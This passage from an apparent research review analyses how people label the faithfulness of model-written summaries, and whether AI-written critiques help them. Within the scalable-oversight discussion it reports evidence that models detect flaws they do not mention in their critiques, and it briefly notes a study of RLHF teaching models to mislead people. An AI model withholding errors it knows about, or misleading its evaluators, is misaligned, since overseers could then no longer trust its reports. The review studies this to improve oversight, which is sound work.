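The number of labellers could itself affect how many errors are caught. If each labeller has a 50% chance of noticing an error, the binary protocol's rule, which was probably two objections out of four, catches it 69% of the time, while a majority vote among three or five labellers catches it 50% of the time. If the other groups used majority votes, the binary protocol was more likely to catch errors for a reason unrelated to its lack of AI help.

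The unknown voting rule for the critique protocol can't fully explain its low score, because critique labellers both missed more errors and raised more false alarms than the binary group. If three of the four labellers had to object before a summary counted as unfaithful, the critique group would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms.

### Agreement between labellers

The hybrid labellers' Fleiss's kappa was 0.23, close to the experts' 0.27 and far below the sentence-level labellers' 0.85. Subbiah and colleagues report no kappa for the binary, critique or debate-style protocols, so we can't tell from the study whether reading a critique or a pair of arguments makes labellers agree more.

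The hybrid figure is lower than one might expect from three people who read the same list of possible errors. If they had all accepted every error GPT-4 listed, they would have agreed on nearly everything. They evidently accepted some and rejected others, and often differed about which.

The figure of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with later agreement rates. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah and colleagues compared human-written and model-written summaries for 15 of the stories. All three labellers agreed on 76% of the sentences in the human-written summaries and 73% in the model-written ones. If the other 27% in the model-written summaries were two-to-one splits, average pairwise agreement was 0.73 + 0.27/3 = 0.82. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no label is at least 0.5, so kappa can be at most (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. It would be lower still if most sentences were labelled faithful,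 because chance agreement would be higher.

Even perfect agreement on the other 17 stories would not raise the overall figure to 0.85. Either the 73% comes from a new round of labelling or the team calculated one of the two figures differently. Until the discrepancy is explained, 0.85 is weak evidence of how consistent sentence-level labelling is.

### What the authors recommend

Subbiah and colleagues draw four recommendations from the study. The first is to use several protocols and several groups of people, because any one of them will miss errors and make the summarising models look better than they are. The data support this well. Sentence-level labelling, a careful and fairly standard method, found 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, which is 58% and not the two thirds they describe. By that method alone, 64% of the summaries count as faithful, compared with 37.5% on the expanded labels.

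The sentence-level and hybrid labellers together found 56 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, and the experts and hybrid labellers together found 58. Adding a second group to the sentence-level labellers caught around 20 more unfaithful summaries, while adding the third caught only four to six more.

Some errors probably went unnoticed. The overlap between two groups' flags gives an estimate of the total number of unfaithful summaries, just as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two samples. The sentence-level labellers flagged 35 summaries and the experts flagged 43, with 24 in common. If the two groups missed errors independently, the total is about 35 × 43 / 24, or 63. People tend to miss the same subtle details, so the true number is probably higher, unless some of the flags were wrong.

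The second recommendation is to choose labellers carefully, since who does the labelling affects how many errors are found. The evidence is the hiring trial, in which four people from Upwork and four from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave binary verdicts. The Mechanical Turk group called 97% of the summaries faithful and the Upwork group 64%. The trial apparently used the 33 validation summaries, in which case the Mechanical Turk group flagged only one as unfaithful, while the expanded labels count 25.

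Changing the labellers had about as large an effect as changing the protocol. The Upwork group flagged 11 more summaries than the Mechanical Turk group, and the hybrid labellers flagged 10 more than the binary labellers. Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk for this work. The trial had only one group of four labellers from each platform, so it can't show how much labellers vary within a platform, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

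Subbiah and colleagues' third recommendation is to label sentence by sentence, or claim by claim, when precision matters, meaning when it is important to avoid false alarms. The study supports this less than it seems to. They point to the kappa of 0.85 and say that the errors found by the labellers who worked this way were legitimate, but they accepted those errors into the expanded set without the check they applied to the hybrid ones. The binary labellers, who had no such protection, were also right on all 12 of their flags in the validation part.

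A better argument for sentence-level labelling is that people judging a whole summary let errors through. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that human labellers had called faithful but in which each of their five language models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. They reviewed a sample of the sentences that all five models had flagged. Depending on the benchmark, 50% to 89% of these were unfaithful, though the samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences per benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also found that people had passed individual sentences containing an unsupported claim, which favours labelling claim by claim when sentences are long.

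In StorySumm itself, sentence-level labelling has a modest advantage over binary labelling. On the validation split, sentence-level labellers caught 15 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and binary labellers caught 12, but the sentence-level figure benefits from the fact that those labellers helped write the answer key. Sentence-level labels also show which detail a labeller objected to, so someone else can check the objection and merge it with others.

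The last recommendation is to add a high-coverage protocol such as hybrid when finding errors matters most, and then to filter out the false flags. Hybrid's coverage was high even when measured only against the summaries other groups had flagged. Its labellers caught 29 of the 35 flagged by the sentence-level labellers (83%) and 35 of the 43 flagged by the experts (81%). But they flagged 68% of all the summaries, so flagging at random at the same rate would have caught about 68% of those each group had flagged.

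The filtering is also a substantial part of the work. Hybrid labellers flagged 21 summaries that neither of the other groups had flagged, and Subbiah and colleagues confirmed errors in only six of them. They did this filtering themselves, after reading every story and summary in the dataset, and have not tested whether paid labellers could do it as well.

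## Labelling without AI help

In the binary protocol, the labeller gives one yes-or-no answer. To get it right, the labeller has to break the summary into separate claims, find the part of the story that bears on each one, decide whether it supports the claim, and reject the whole summary if a single claim fails.

Zhang and colleagues had a model split the sentences of two summary collections into their smallest checkable claims, and found an average of about five per sentence. A StorySumm summary has about six sentences, so at that rate the labeller has around 30 claims to check.

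Labellers may pass an unfaithful summary because they overlook the error, or because they notice it but forgive it when the rest of the summary is right. Binary labellers passed 13 of the 25 unfaithful validation summaries, and the published results don't show how many of those errors anyone had noticed. If labellers forgive errors, researchers can collect judgements on smaller parts of each summary and apply the one-error rule themselves, but this doesn't help with errors that labellers overlook.

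### Judging smaller pieces

Subbiah and colleagues labelled StorySumm sentence by sentence, following the guidelines for judging long summaries in *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). *LongEval* surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that people evaluated long summaries in only 44 of them. People judged the summary as a whole in 37 of those papers and smaller units, such as sentences, in six. Only 12 of the 44 papers reported a figure for agreement between labellers.

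Krishna and colleagues then compared the two approaches on the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three people rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 1 to 5 for the articles. In the other, three people marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of clauses marked faithful. The table shows the average standard deviation between labellers' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

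| Summaries of | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-by-clause scores |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The improvement comes partly from asking a narrower question. A labeller rating a whole summary must decide both what counts as an error and how much each error matters. Two people who notice the same wrong name might give the summary 60 and 85, even though neither has misread anything. Both would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about the clause with the wrong name.

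The other reason is that averaging many answers reduces the effect of each mistake. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each labeller gets each clause wrong 10% of the time, independently. Each labeller then makes two mistakes per summary on average, but the standard deviation of a labeller's score is only √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or 6.7 points, about what Krishna and colleagues found for the stories.

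The strict rule offers no such protection. If all 20 clauses are faithful, a labeller with the same 10% error rate will pass all of them only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Two labellers can therefore give a summary nearly identical scores but opposite verdicts. LongEval is good evidence for using small units when the aim is a score out of 100, but weaker evidence for using them to produce yes-or-no labels like those in StorySumm, because nobody in the LongEval experiment gave a yes-or-no verdict on a whole summary. Different people also did the two kinds of labelling, so differences between them could explain some of the gap.

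The voting rule in StorySumm partly offsets this. A single labeller who wrongly objects to 10% of faithful sentences would pass a summary of six faithful sentences 53% of the time. If two of three such labellers must object to the same sentence for the summary to fail, it passes 84% of the time. However, the rule also misses more errors. If each labeller has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, at least two of the three will notice it only 22% of the time.

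To save labour, Krishna and colleagues also tried keeping only a random half of the clause judgements. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from the full set (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between labellers grew by 30–40%. Sampling doesn't suit the strict rule, because if a summary has only one bad clause, a labeller who sees half the clauses has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may miss problems in summaries with few errors, but they found that the models of the time made many.

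The researchers had less success highlighting the passages of the source most relevant to each clause. Labellers judged 50 clauses with an inserted error, such as a swapped name or a negation, and 50 without. They were right 93% of the time with no highlights and 92% with them, whether software or the researchers picked the passages. Highlights did speed up labelling of the first five clauses of each summary, from a median of 116 seconds per clause to 85 with the software's choices. After that the labellers knew the story and hardly needed them. Inserted errors of this kind are fairly easy to spot, so accuracy had little room to improve. But most of the labellers questioned afterwards said they had to read the whole source anyway, and one complained that the highlighted passages sometimes left out things like a character's name.

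That growing familiarity may be an advantage of working through a summary piece by piece, since the labeller goes back to the story for each new sentence. This can catch errors like one in StorySumm, where the narrator is a man who says he had no trouble listening to his mom. The summary refers to "her mother" in one place and calls the same person "he" in another. Of the three groups that labelled the whole dataset, only the sentence-level labellers caught the wrong pronoun, which someone reading for the plot could easily miss.

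Labellers can still miss an error in a sentence that also contains several correct claims. Zhang and colleagues checked sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which five models all found an unsupported claim. Among ten such sentences from each of two collections, they confirmed four errors in one collection and five in the other. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, the number in the source. Another said a resolution had passed with unanimous support, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Subbiah and colleagues did not split StorySumm sentences any further, citing earlier work that had found limited benefit in doing so.

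### Who does the labelling

Smaller units won't help much if labellers aren't paying attention. In the StorySumm hiring trial, Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of summaries faithful, Upwork workers 64%, and the study's authors 45%.

The Mechanical Turk group did no better than chance when scored against the expanded labels for the 33 validation summaries, which the trial apparently used. The group flagged only one summary. If that summary was unfaithful, the group caught one of 25 unfaithful summaries and passed all eight faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52%. If it was faithful, the balanced accuracy was 44%.

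A more relaxed idea of faithfulness does not explain the Mechanical Turk workers' judgements in general. Krishna and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which candidates judged clauses from story summaries. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the clauses, so they knew the right answers. Mechanical Turk workers got 62% right, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.15, although all of them had the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90%. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71.

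The gap between the Upwork group and the authors is harder to interpret, because the authors had more experience and also discussed their disagreements, while the Upwork workers only voted. Discussion alone might have closed some of the gap. If one Upwork worker spots a real error, three colleagues can outvote them without hearing what it was.

Both teams screened the people they hired for fine-grained labelling, but neither test was very demanding. Krishna and colleagues required a score of 85% on clauses with swapped names and negations, while the only error in the StorySumm test was a made-up promotion. Someone could pass either test and still miss a subtle detail, such as a Valentine's dinner with only one plate.

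### Do people average?

ChatGPT's summary of the valentine story has three sentences, and the second contains the error about the dinner. The sentence scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. A labeller who marks the summary "faithful" because it is mostly right is in effect using the average instead of the minimum. A labeller could make the same mistake with the second sentence, because its only false claim is about whom the meal is for.

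Zhang and colleagues call this tendency Averaging Bias. Their test compares how well the minimum and the mean of language models' sentence judgements correlate with a benchmark's own labels. If people apply the strict rule and the model judge is perfect, the minimum equals the human label every time and the correlation is 1. The mean can't do as well. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p, independently of the others, the square of its correlation with the human label is

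M pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + p² + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. If the mean fits the labels at least as well as the minimum does, something other than the strict rule must have produced the labels.

This reasoning fails when the judge makes too many mistakes. One false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but lowers the mean of three sentences only from 1 to 2/3. If the judge in the same example gets 10% of sentences wrong, then by Zhang and colleagues' formulas the minimum's correlation with perfectly strict human labels falls to 0.586 and the mean's to 0.592. The mean fits slightly better even though none of the labellers averaged. The test is therefore valid only if the judge's error rate is below a threshold, which depends on how long the summaries are and how many of their sentences are faithful.

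Zhang and colleagues used five fairly small open-weight models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. To estimate each model's error rate, they themselves labelled the sentences of 25 summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Judges for which the mean fits better | Correlation for the largest judge (minimum, mean) | Judges' estimated error rates | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
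| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 12–16% | 17.5% |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 14–29% | 32.2% |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 13–28% | none below 50% |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 10–24% | none below 50% |

Every estimated error rate is below its threshold, but with so few sentences the estimates are rough. Some of the 95% intervals in Zhang and colleagues' appendix extend above the thresholds, although they write that the intervals are below them. The upper end is above the 17.5% threshold for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN, and above the 32.2% threshold for three of them on AggreFact-Other. Judge error could therefore explain the result on those two benchmarks.

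A bigger problem is that most of the labels don't come from a person judging a whole summary. On HaluEval, which has the clearest result, no person judged the summaries. Its creators took the summaries published with news articles as faithful and had ChatGPT write false ones, so the result there can't show how people combine sentences into an overall judgement. Outside HaluEval, according to the appendix's account of each dataset, people rated the summary as a whole for only about a quarter of the items. For many of the others, people marked individual claims, sentences or phrases, and researchers then applied a strict rule. If the mean fits those labels better, the reason can't be that a labeller averaged over the summary.

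Many texts in AggreFact-Other, the other benchmark with a unanimous result, are answers to questions, and the software that split them into sentences often produced fragments. Zhang and colleagues labelled a sample by hand and set aside 54% of the pieces as unclear or incomplete, which left only 28 for estimating the judges' error rates.

The weaker results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that labellers were strict, either. Zhang and colleagues simulated labellers who follow the strict rule for some summaries and average for the others, passing a summary if at least half its sentences are faithful. With a perfect judge, the mean would be ahead by only 0.03 in correlation on AggreFact-CNN even if 60% of the labels came from averaging. On DiverSumm, the two correlations would be equal if 40% of the labels did.

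Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that something is wrong with the labels when they manually checked sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful. They confirmed that 10 of the 13 rejected sentences were unfaithful on AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 on AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 on DiverSumm and 24 of 27 on HaluEval. Without HaluEval, the total is 37 of 51, or 73%. Some of the errors were trivial. One summary included a line from the web page telling readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The reviewer was one of the study's authors and had to label only the rejected sentences, so they knew which ones the models had rejected.

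Such errors are much more common in some datasets than in others. All five models rejected a sentence in 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm and 40% on AggreFact-Other. Combined with the confirmation rates, this suggests that only 1–2% of the "faithful" AggreFact-CNN summaries contain such an error. The true figure is probably higher, because an error doesn't count if even one of the five small models misses it. In the hand-labelled sample from AggreFact-CNN, people found a mixture of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28% of summaries, while the models on average found such a mixture in only 14% of the full benchmark.

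A confirmed error proves that the label is wrong, but not that anyone noticed the error and forgave it. To find out whether people missed errors or forgave them, researchers could have the same people judge each summary as a whole and then sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues used models because they had no human sentence labels on that scale. Their proof also assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent and that it passes bad sentences as often as it flags good ones, which is unlikely to be true of real models. The safest conclusion is that summaries labelled faithful as a whole can contain errors that a sentence-by-sentence check would find. Averaging is a plausible reason why some of these errors were let through.

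### Claims with no single right label

Every missed error so far has been the labeller's mistake, but some disagreements aren't mistakes, such as the one over whether a summary may call a story's strange figures aliens.

In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah and colleagues tested whether wording causes such disagreements. They had Claude 3.5 rewrite StorySumm sentences to be either more objective or more open to interpretation, for instance by adding a plausible detail the story doesn't mention. Three labellers then judged whether each sentence was faithful. All three agreed on 56% of the objective versions and 27% of those more open to interpretation. Three labellers flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time.

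The team also proposed evaluating summaries by rewriting them. A model reads the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary, and either repeats the sentence unchanged or makes the smallest edit that removes the problem. In the alien example, the rewrite replaces the aliens with wording closer to the story's. The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric (ARM) is whether the sentence changed. The size of the edit roughly measures how far the original was from being clearly faithful, and the rewrite shows what was wrong with it.

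To see whether the rewrites helped, Subbiah and colleagues showed labellers either the original sentence or Claude's rewrite. All three labellers agreed on 36.4% of the originals and 57.5% of the rewrites. When shown both versions, labellers preferred the rewrite 77% of the time.

Clearer wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase in agreement. A majority of labellers called only 20% of the originals faithful, compared with 89% of the rewrites. Most of the originals were therefore sentences that labellers tended to reject, and the rewrites corrected them. Chance agreement is also higher when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The published percentages match 44 originals and 47 rewrites. If every answer was yes or no, Fleiss's kappa was between −0.05 and 0.13 for the originals and between 0.03 and 0.24 for the rewrites. Agreement beyond chance may therefore have improved, but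 it was still low for the rewrites.

ARM doesn't clearly separate ambiguity from error. With Claude 3.5 and a prompt aimed at both problems, it changed 341 of the 568 StorySumm sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 69% at identifying sentences the team had marked subjective and 68% at identifying those labellers had marked unfaithful. The two scores are close partly because the two groups overlap so much. A developer can use ARM to find sentences that need another look, but not to tell which of them are wrong.

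Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, took a different approach and gave unclear cases labels of their own. Their benchmark, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries, mostly of factual texts. It has two categories for unclear cases:

- Out-Dependent: the document alone doesn't establish the claim, but the document plus outside knowledge does. One article says Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will see that as a plain restatement, but the article never says that the jacket goes to the winner of the Masters.
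- Ambiguous: the sentence has more than one reasonable reading, and the right label depends on which one the reader picks. One summary says a factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports 2007 as the date of the protests but not of the move.

Labellers could mark a sentence Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact. This is a more definite test than asking whether a typical reader would accept the claim. Two graduate students did the labelling, and each sentence had a second review. Five models also flagged possible mistakes for the students to recheck.

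About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% unfaithful, 9% Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% Ambiguous. Most of the rest stated no facts. The Ambiguous share is low compared with StorySumm, where most of the unfaithful sentences were also subjective, but the definitions differ. Ding and colleagues call a sentence Ambiguous only if it can be read in two ways that lead to different labels, while Subbiah and colleagues also counted small assumptions and skipped causes. Fiction also leaves more unsaid on purpose, and annotators can't look up what a character meant on the web.

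How labellers classify unclear cases can change a summarising model's measured error rate. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% fell into the two unclear categories. With a yes-or-no label, its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether labellers accept outside knowledge and generous readings.

The effect can be larger for whole summaries. If each sentence in a six-sentence summary independently has a 15% chance of being unfaithful and a 9% chance of being unclear, 18% of such summaries will have no clearly unfaithful sentence but at least one unclear one (0.85⁶ − 0.76⁶). The verdict on these summaries depends entirely on how the labeller treats the unclear sentences. If labellers and the people who made the answer key each decide these cases using their own judgement, they will often disagree, and their disagreements will count as labelling errors. In the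 extreme case where they agree only half the time, a labeller who makes no mistakes would have an accuracy of 91%.

This affects any protocol that researchers score on a yes-or-no label, with or without AI help. A protocol can change how strictly people read as well as how many errors they notice. For example, GPT-4 objected that "transported to different moments in his life" implies actual time travel. A labeller who accepts this objection gains a point if the answer key counts such implications as errors and loses one if it doesn't, but their understanding of the story is the same in both cases.

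Researchers could leave out the unclear items, as Ding and colleagues did when calculating balanced accuracy for automatic checkers. That gives a cleaner comparison, but only on the easier items. They could also add a third label or publish how the votes split. Both would preserve the disagreement, but someone deciding, say, whether to publish a summary would still have to choose a single answer. The easiest improvement is to tell labellers how much they may infer. StorySumm's labellers were instructed to reject details that the story doesn't support, but the definition they were given doesn't specify whether a reasonable inference counts as support.

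## Showing labellers a model-written critique

A model-written critique might help a labeller who would otherwise miss an error, because confirming an error is much easier than finding it, as with the single plate at the Valentine's dinner. Smaller units and clearer instructions don't help if the labeller never notices the error.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument for mathematics. A person may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but can often check a single step that someone claims is wrong. The paper defines a witness as evidence that proves an answer wrong and that a person can verify from a short excerpt. If nobody has produced a witness so far, the answer may still be wrong.

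A critique works better for some faithfulness errors than for others. If a summary contradicts the story, one line of the story can prove it. If a summary adds something, such as the promotion in StorySumm's hiring test, the labeller has to read the whole story to be sure that it never mentions a promotion. A critique still helps, since looking for one thing is easier than checking 30 claims.

Marro and colleagues also assume that the checker never confirms a false witness, but people sometimes do. StorySumm's hybrid labellers accepted GPT-4's false claim that Hope wasn't a victim of the curse.

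### How OpenAI trained a critic

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critiques on a task close to faithfulness labelling. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king called Steve, and a model wrote that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting is a video game (Minecraft).

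The team at OpenAI built the critic in three rounds:

1. Labellers wrote over 6,000 topics and summaries for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers trained a model to imitate them.
2. Labellers criticised the model's summaries, making one specific complaint at a time and grading its severity. About 15,000 of these critiques went into the training data.
3. A model trained on those critiques wrote 8 to 16 new ones per summary, and labellers marked which were helpful. This added about 42,000 judgements.

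The final model learned all the tasks together, so the same model wrote summaries and criticised them. It could also estimate whether a labeller would find a critique helpful:

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Like GPT-4 in StorySumm's hybrid protocol, the critic had to find fault even with a perfect summary. The researchers could then use the helpfulness score to rank weak criticisms lower.

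### Eight critiques per summary

The main experiment used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, at least twice the average length of a StorySumm story. Each topic had three summaries: one by the model, one written honestly by a labeller, and one by the same labeller with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers judged each kind with and without help, making six conditions, with a different labeller for each.

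The labellers had to list every flaw they could find and rate the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Those with help saw eight critiques, minus any duplicates, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores displayed. Clicking on a critique copied it into the labeller's own list. Labellers could then edit the text, but did so for only 15% of the critiques they used.

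Labellers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and gave an average rating of 4.9 instead of 5.6. An earlier trial suggests that labellers find more flaws when they see more critiques. They found 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

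A labeller might copy bad complaints along with good ones, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily more accurate. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries whether other labellers had found the planted flaw and whether those labellers' remaining complaints were valid.

| Misleading summaries | No help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
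| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid complaints per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques clearly helped labellers find planted flaws. The gain was 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 32 points calculated from the published standard errors. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the flaws.

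The share of complaints that were valid barely changed, so labellers weren't copying critiques indiscriminately. But because they made more complaints, the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. This does little harm if someone filters the list later. But under the strict rule for faithfulness, one invalid complaint is enough to fail a good summary. The check can't show how often that would happen, because every summary in it had a real flaw.

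### Missing content or false content?

Labellers in this experiment could object to anything that made a summary worse. They sorted their complaints into coverage (something relevant is missing), accuracy (something is wrong), coherence and other. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, which also had the biggest increase in flaws found. Accuracy complaints rose modestly.

The instructions for writing misleading summaries asked for both contradictions of the text and important omissions, so the rise from 27% to 45% doesn't measure faithfulness alone. A labeller who followed StorySumm's definition would have to ignore many of the flaws that it counts as a success to find here.

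One of the paper's randomly chosen samples lists eight critiques of a summary about measures against the coronavirus. Most are about irrelevant or unnecessary material, and the highest-scoring one is that the last sentence is irrelevant. Only the second-highest identifies a specific unsupported claim, that Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from outbreaks. A faithfulness labeller would want that critique at the top, but the model scores critiques by their predicted general helpfulness.

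Saunders and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but only indirect evidence that they improve faithfulness labels.

### What a model detects but doesn't explain

Labellers can use what a critic model detects only if the model describes it. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect more flaws than they could describe. Each model could estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw without naming the flaw, and could separately write a critique.

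To compare the two abilities on one scale, the researchers used each of them to choose between two summaries of the same topic:

- Detection: choose the summary that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- Critique: have the model write one critique of each summary, ask a person how valid and severe the critiques are, and choose the summary with the milder one.

The detection-versus-critique gap is the quality of the summaries chosen by detection minus the quality of those chosen by critique. Suppose summary A leaves out a minor character and summary B invents a wedding. If the model gives B a higher probability of being flawed but its critique of B mentions only a comma, detection picks A and critique picks B, because the probability carried useful information that the critique left out.

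On the summaries, choosing by detection worked better than choosing by critique, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Showing people eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Detection also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. OpenAI concluded in its announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

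The measured gap may overstate the models' knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor, and predict a flaw without having found one. A critique could not give labellers a way to check such a guess. The gap could also be too small, because a person removed bad complaints in the critique method but not in detection.

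Later tests suggest that models sometimes fail to report errors they can detect. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave models questions built on false premises. The models seldom objected unprompted, but when told to check for errors, GPT-4.1 identified 73% of the flaws and o4-mini 74%. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in models' written reasoning, and the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Neither study used summaries, but the results give labellers a reason not to treat a detail's absence from a critique as evidence that the detail is right.

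### Why the StorySumm critiques may have failed

StorySumm's critique labellers did worse than its binary labellers. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why critiques helped in only one of them.

| | Saunders and colleagues | StorySumm critique protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | A model trained on labellers' critiques | Claude, with a prompt |
| Help shown | Up to eight separate complaints, ranked | One general critique |
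| Could the critic approve the summary? | No | Yes |
| Labeller's task | List flaws of any kind | Give one verdict on faithfulness |
| Main measure | Flaws found | Balanced accuracy |

Neither team varied these features one at a time, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

The labeller's task probably explains much of this. A valid complaint always counts as a gain in a list of flaws, but an invalid complaint can cancel that gain when the labeller has to give a verdict. As a rough illustration, suppose that labellers make invalid complaints about faithful summaries as often as they did about misleading ones, and that these complaints are spread randomly across summaries. An unaided labeller would then wrongly flag about a fifth of faithful summaries, and a labeller with critiques about a third. If the planted flaws are the only errors to catch, the labeller with critiques would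 catch two-thirds more of them, but balanced accuracy would rise only from 53% to 56%.

Saunders and colleagues report some direct evidence on this point in an appendix. Before asking labellers to list flaws, they had them compare summaries, and used the combined judgement of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been chance, and the team dropped the task because it needed too much labelling to show an effect. The benefit of model-written critiques was therefore much less clear for comparing summaries, which is closer to giving a verdict, than for listing flaws.

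Another possible cause is that the critique reassured labellers, as Claude's mild critique of the summary about Daniel might have. The OpenAI critic's output contained only complaints, so it could distract labellers but not reassure them. Someone with all 33 critiques could test this by checking whether labellers missed more errors when Claude's critique was favourable.

Claude may also have missed the errors. It had one attempt per summary, with no ranking to pick the best of several critiques. A third of the summaries came from Claude-2, and models can be poor at checking their own work. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when checking its own reasoning than when checking other models'. Self-checking can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI critic also checked its own model's summaries and still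 helped.

Finally, with so few summaries and labellers, chance may explain part of the StorySumm result.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI returned to critiques two years later in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which provided a training signal tied to a known error.

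CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they wrote more comprehensive reviews than they did alone. The contractors helped mainly by filtering out invented bugs and trivial complaints, so their reviews contained fewer of these than CriticGPT's own, though more than reviews written without help.

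The researchers could control how much the critic complained. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of passages criticised

The reward score is a model's estimate of how highly contractors would rate the critique. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but include more false ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best labels, because testing each one would have required a separate round of labelling and training.

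They also tested the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, and some may come from the critique persuading reviewers. But the result also suggests that contractors miss a fair number of errors in ordinary text they approve.

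### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies make it seem less likely that a critique alone improves a person's verdict. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer exam questions with increasing help from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. (A different team measured how RLHF teaches models to mislead people.) At one stage the graduates saw two model-written answers to each question, and at the next they also saw two model-written critiques comparing those answers. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 64, reconstructed from the published percentages.

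| Exam and model size | No help | Two answers | Two answers and two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 28 | 34 | 36 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 28 | 44 | 45 |
| English reading, 7B | 22 | 38 | 43 |
| English reading, 72B | 22 | 43 | 41 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques raised the total from 159 to 165 out of 256, or about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the model also criticised its own critiques, the total was 164.

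Critiques written by other people looked more useful. Across five exams, they raised average accuracy by 4.6 points compared with seeing two people's answers alone. But the average gain fell to 1.6 points when Wen, Lou and colleagues compared the critiques with a majority vote that used the same human effort. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pooling several opinions, which a labelling team can do without critiques.

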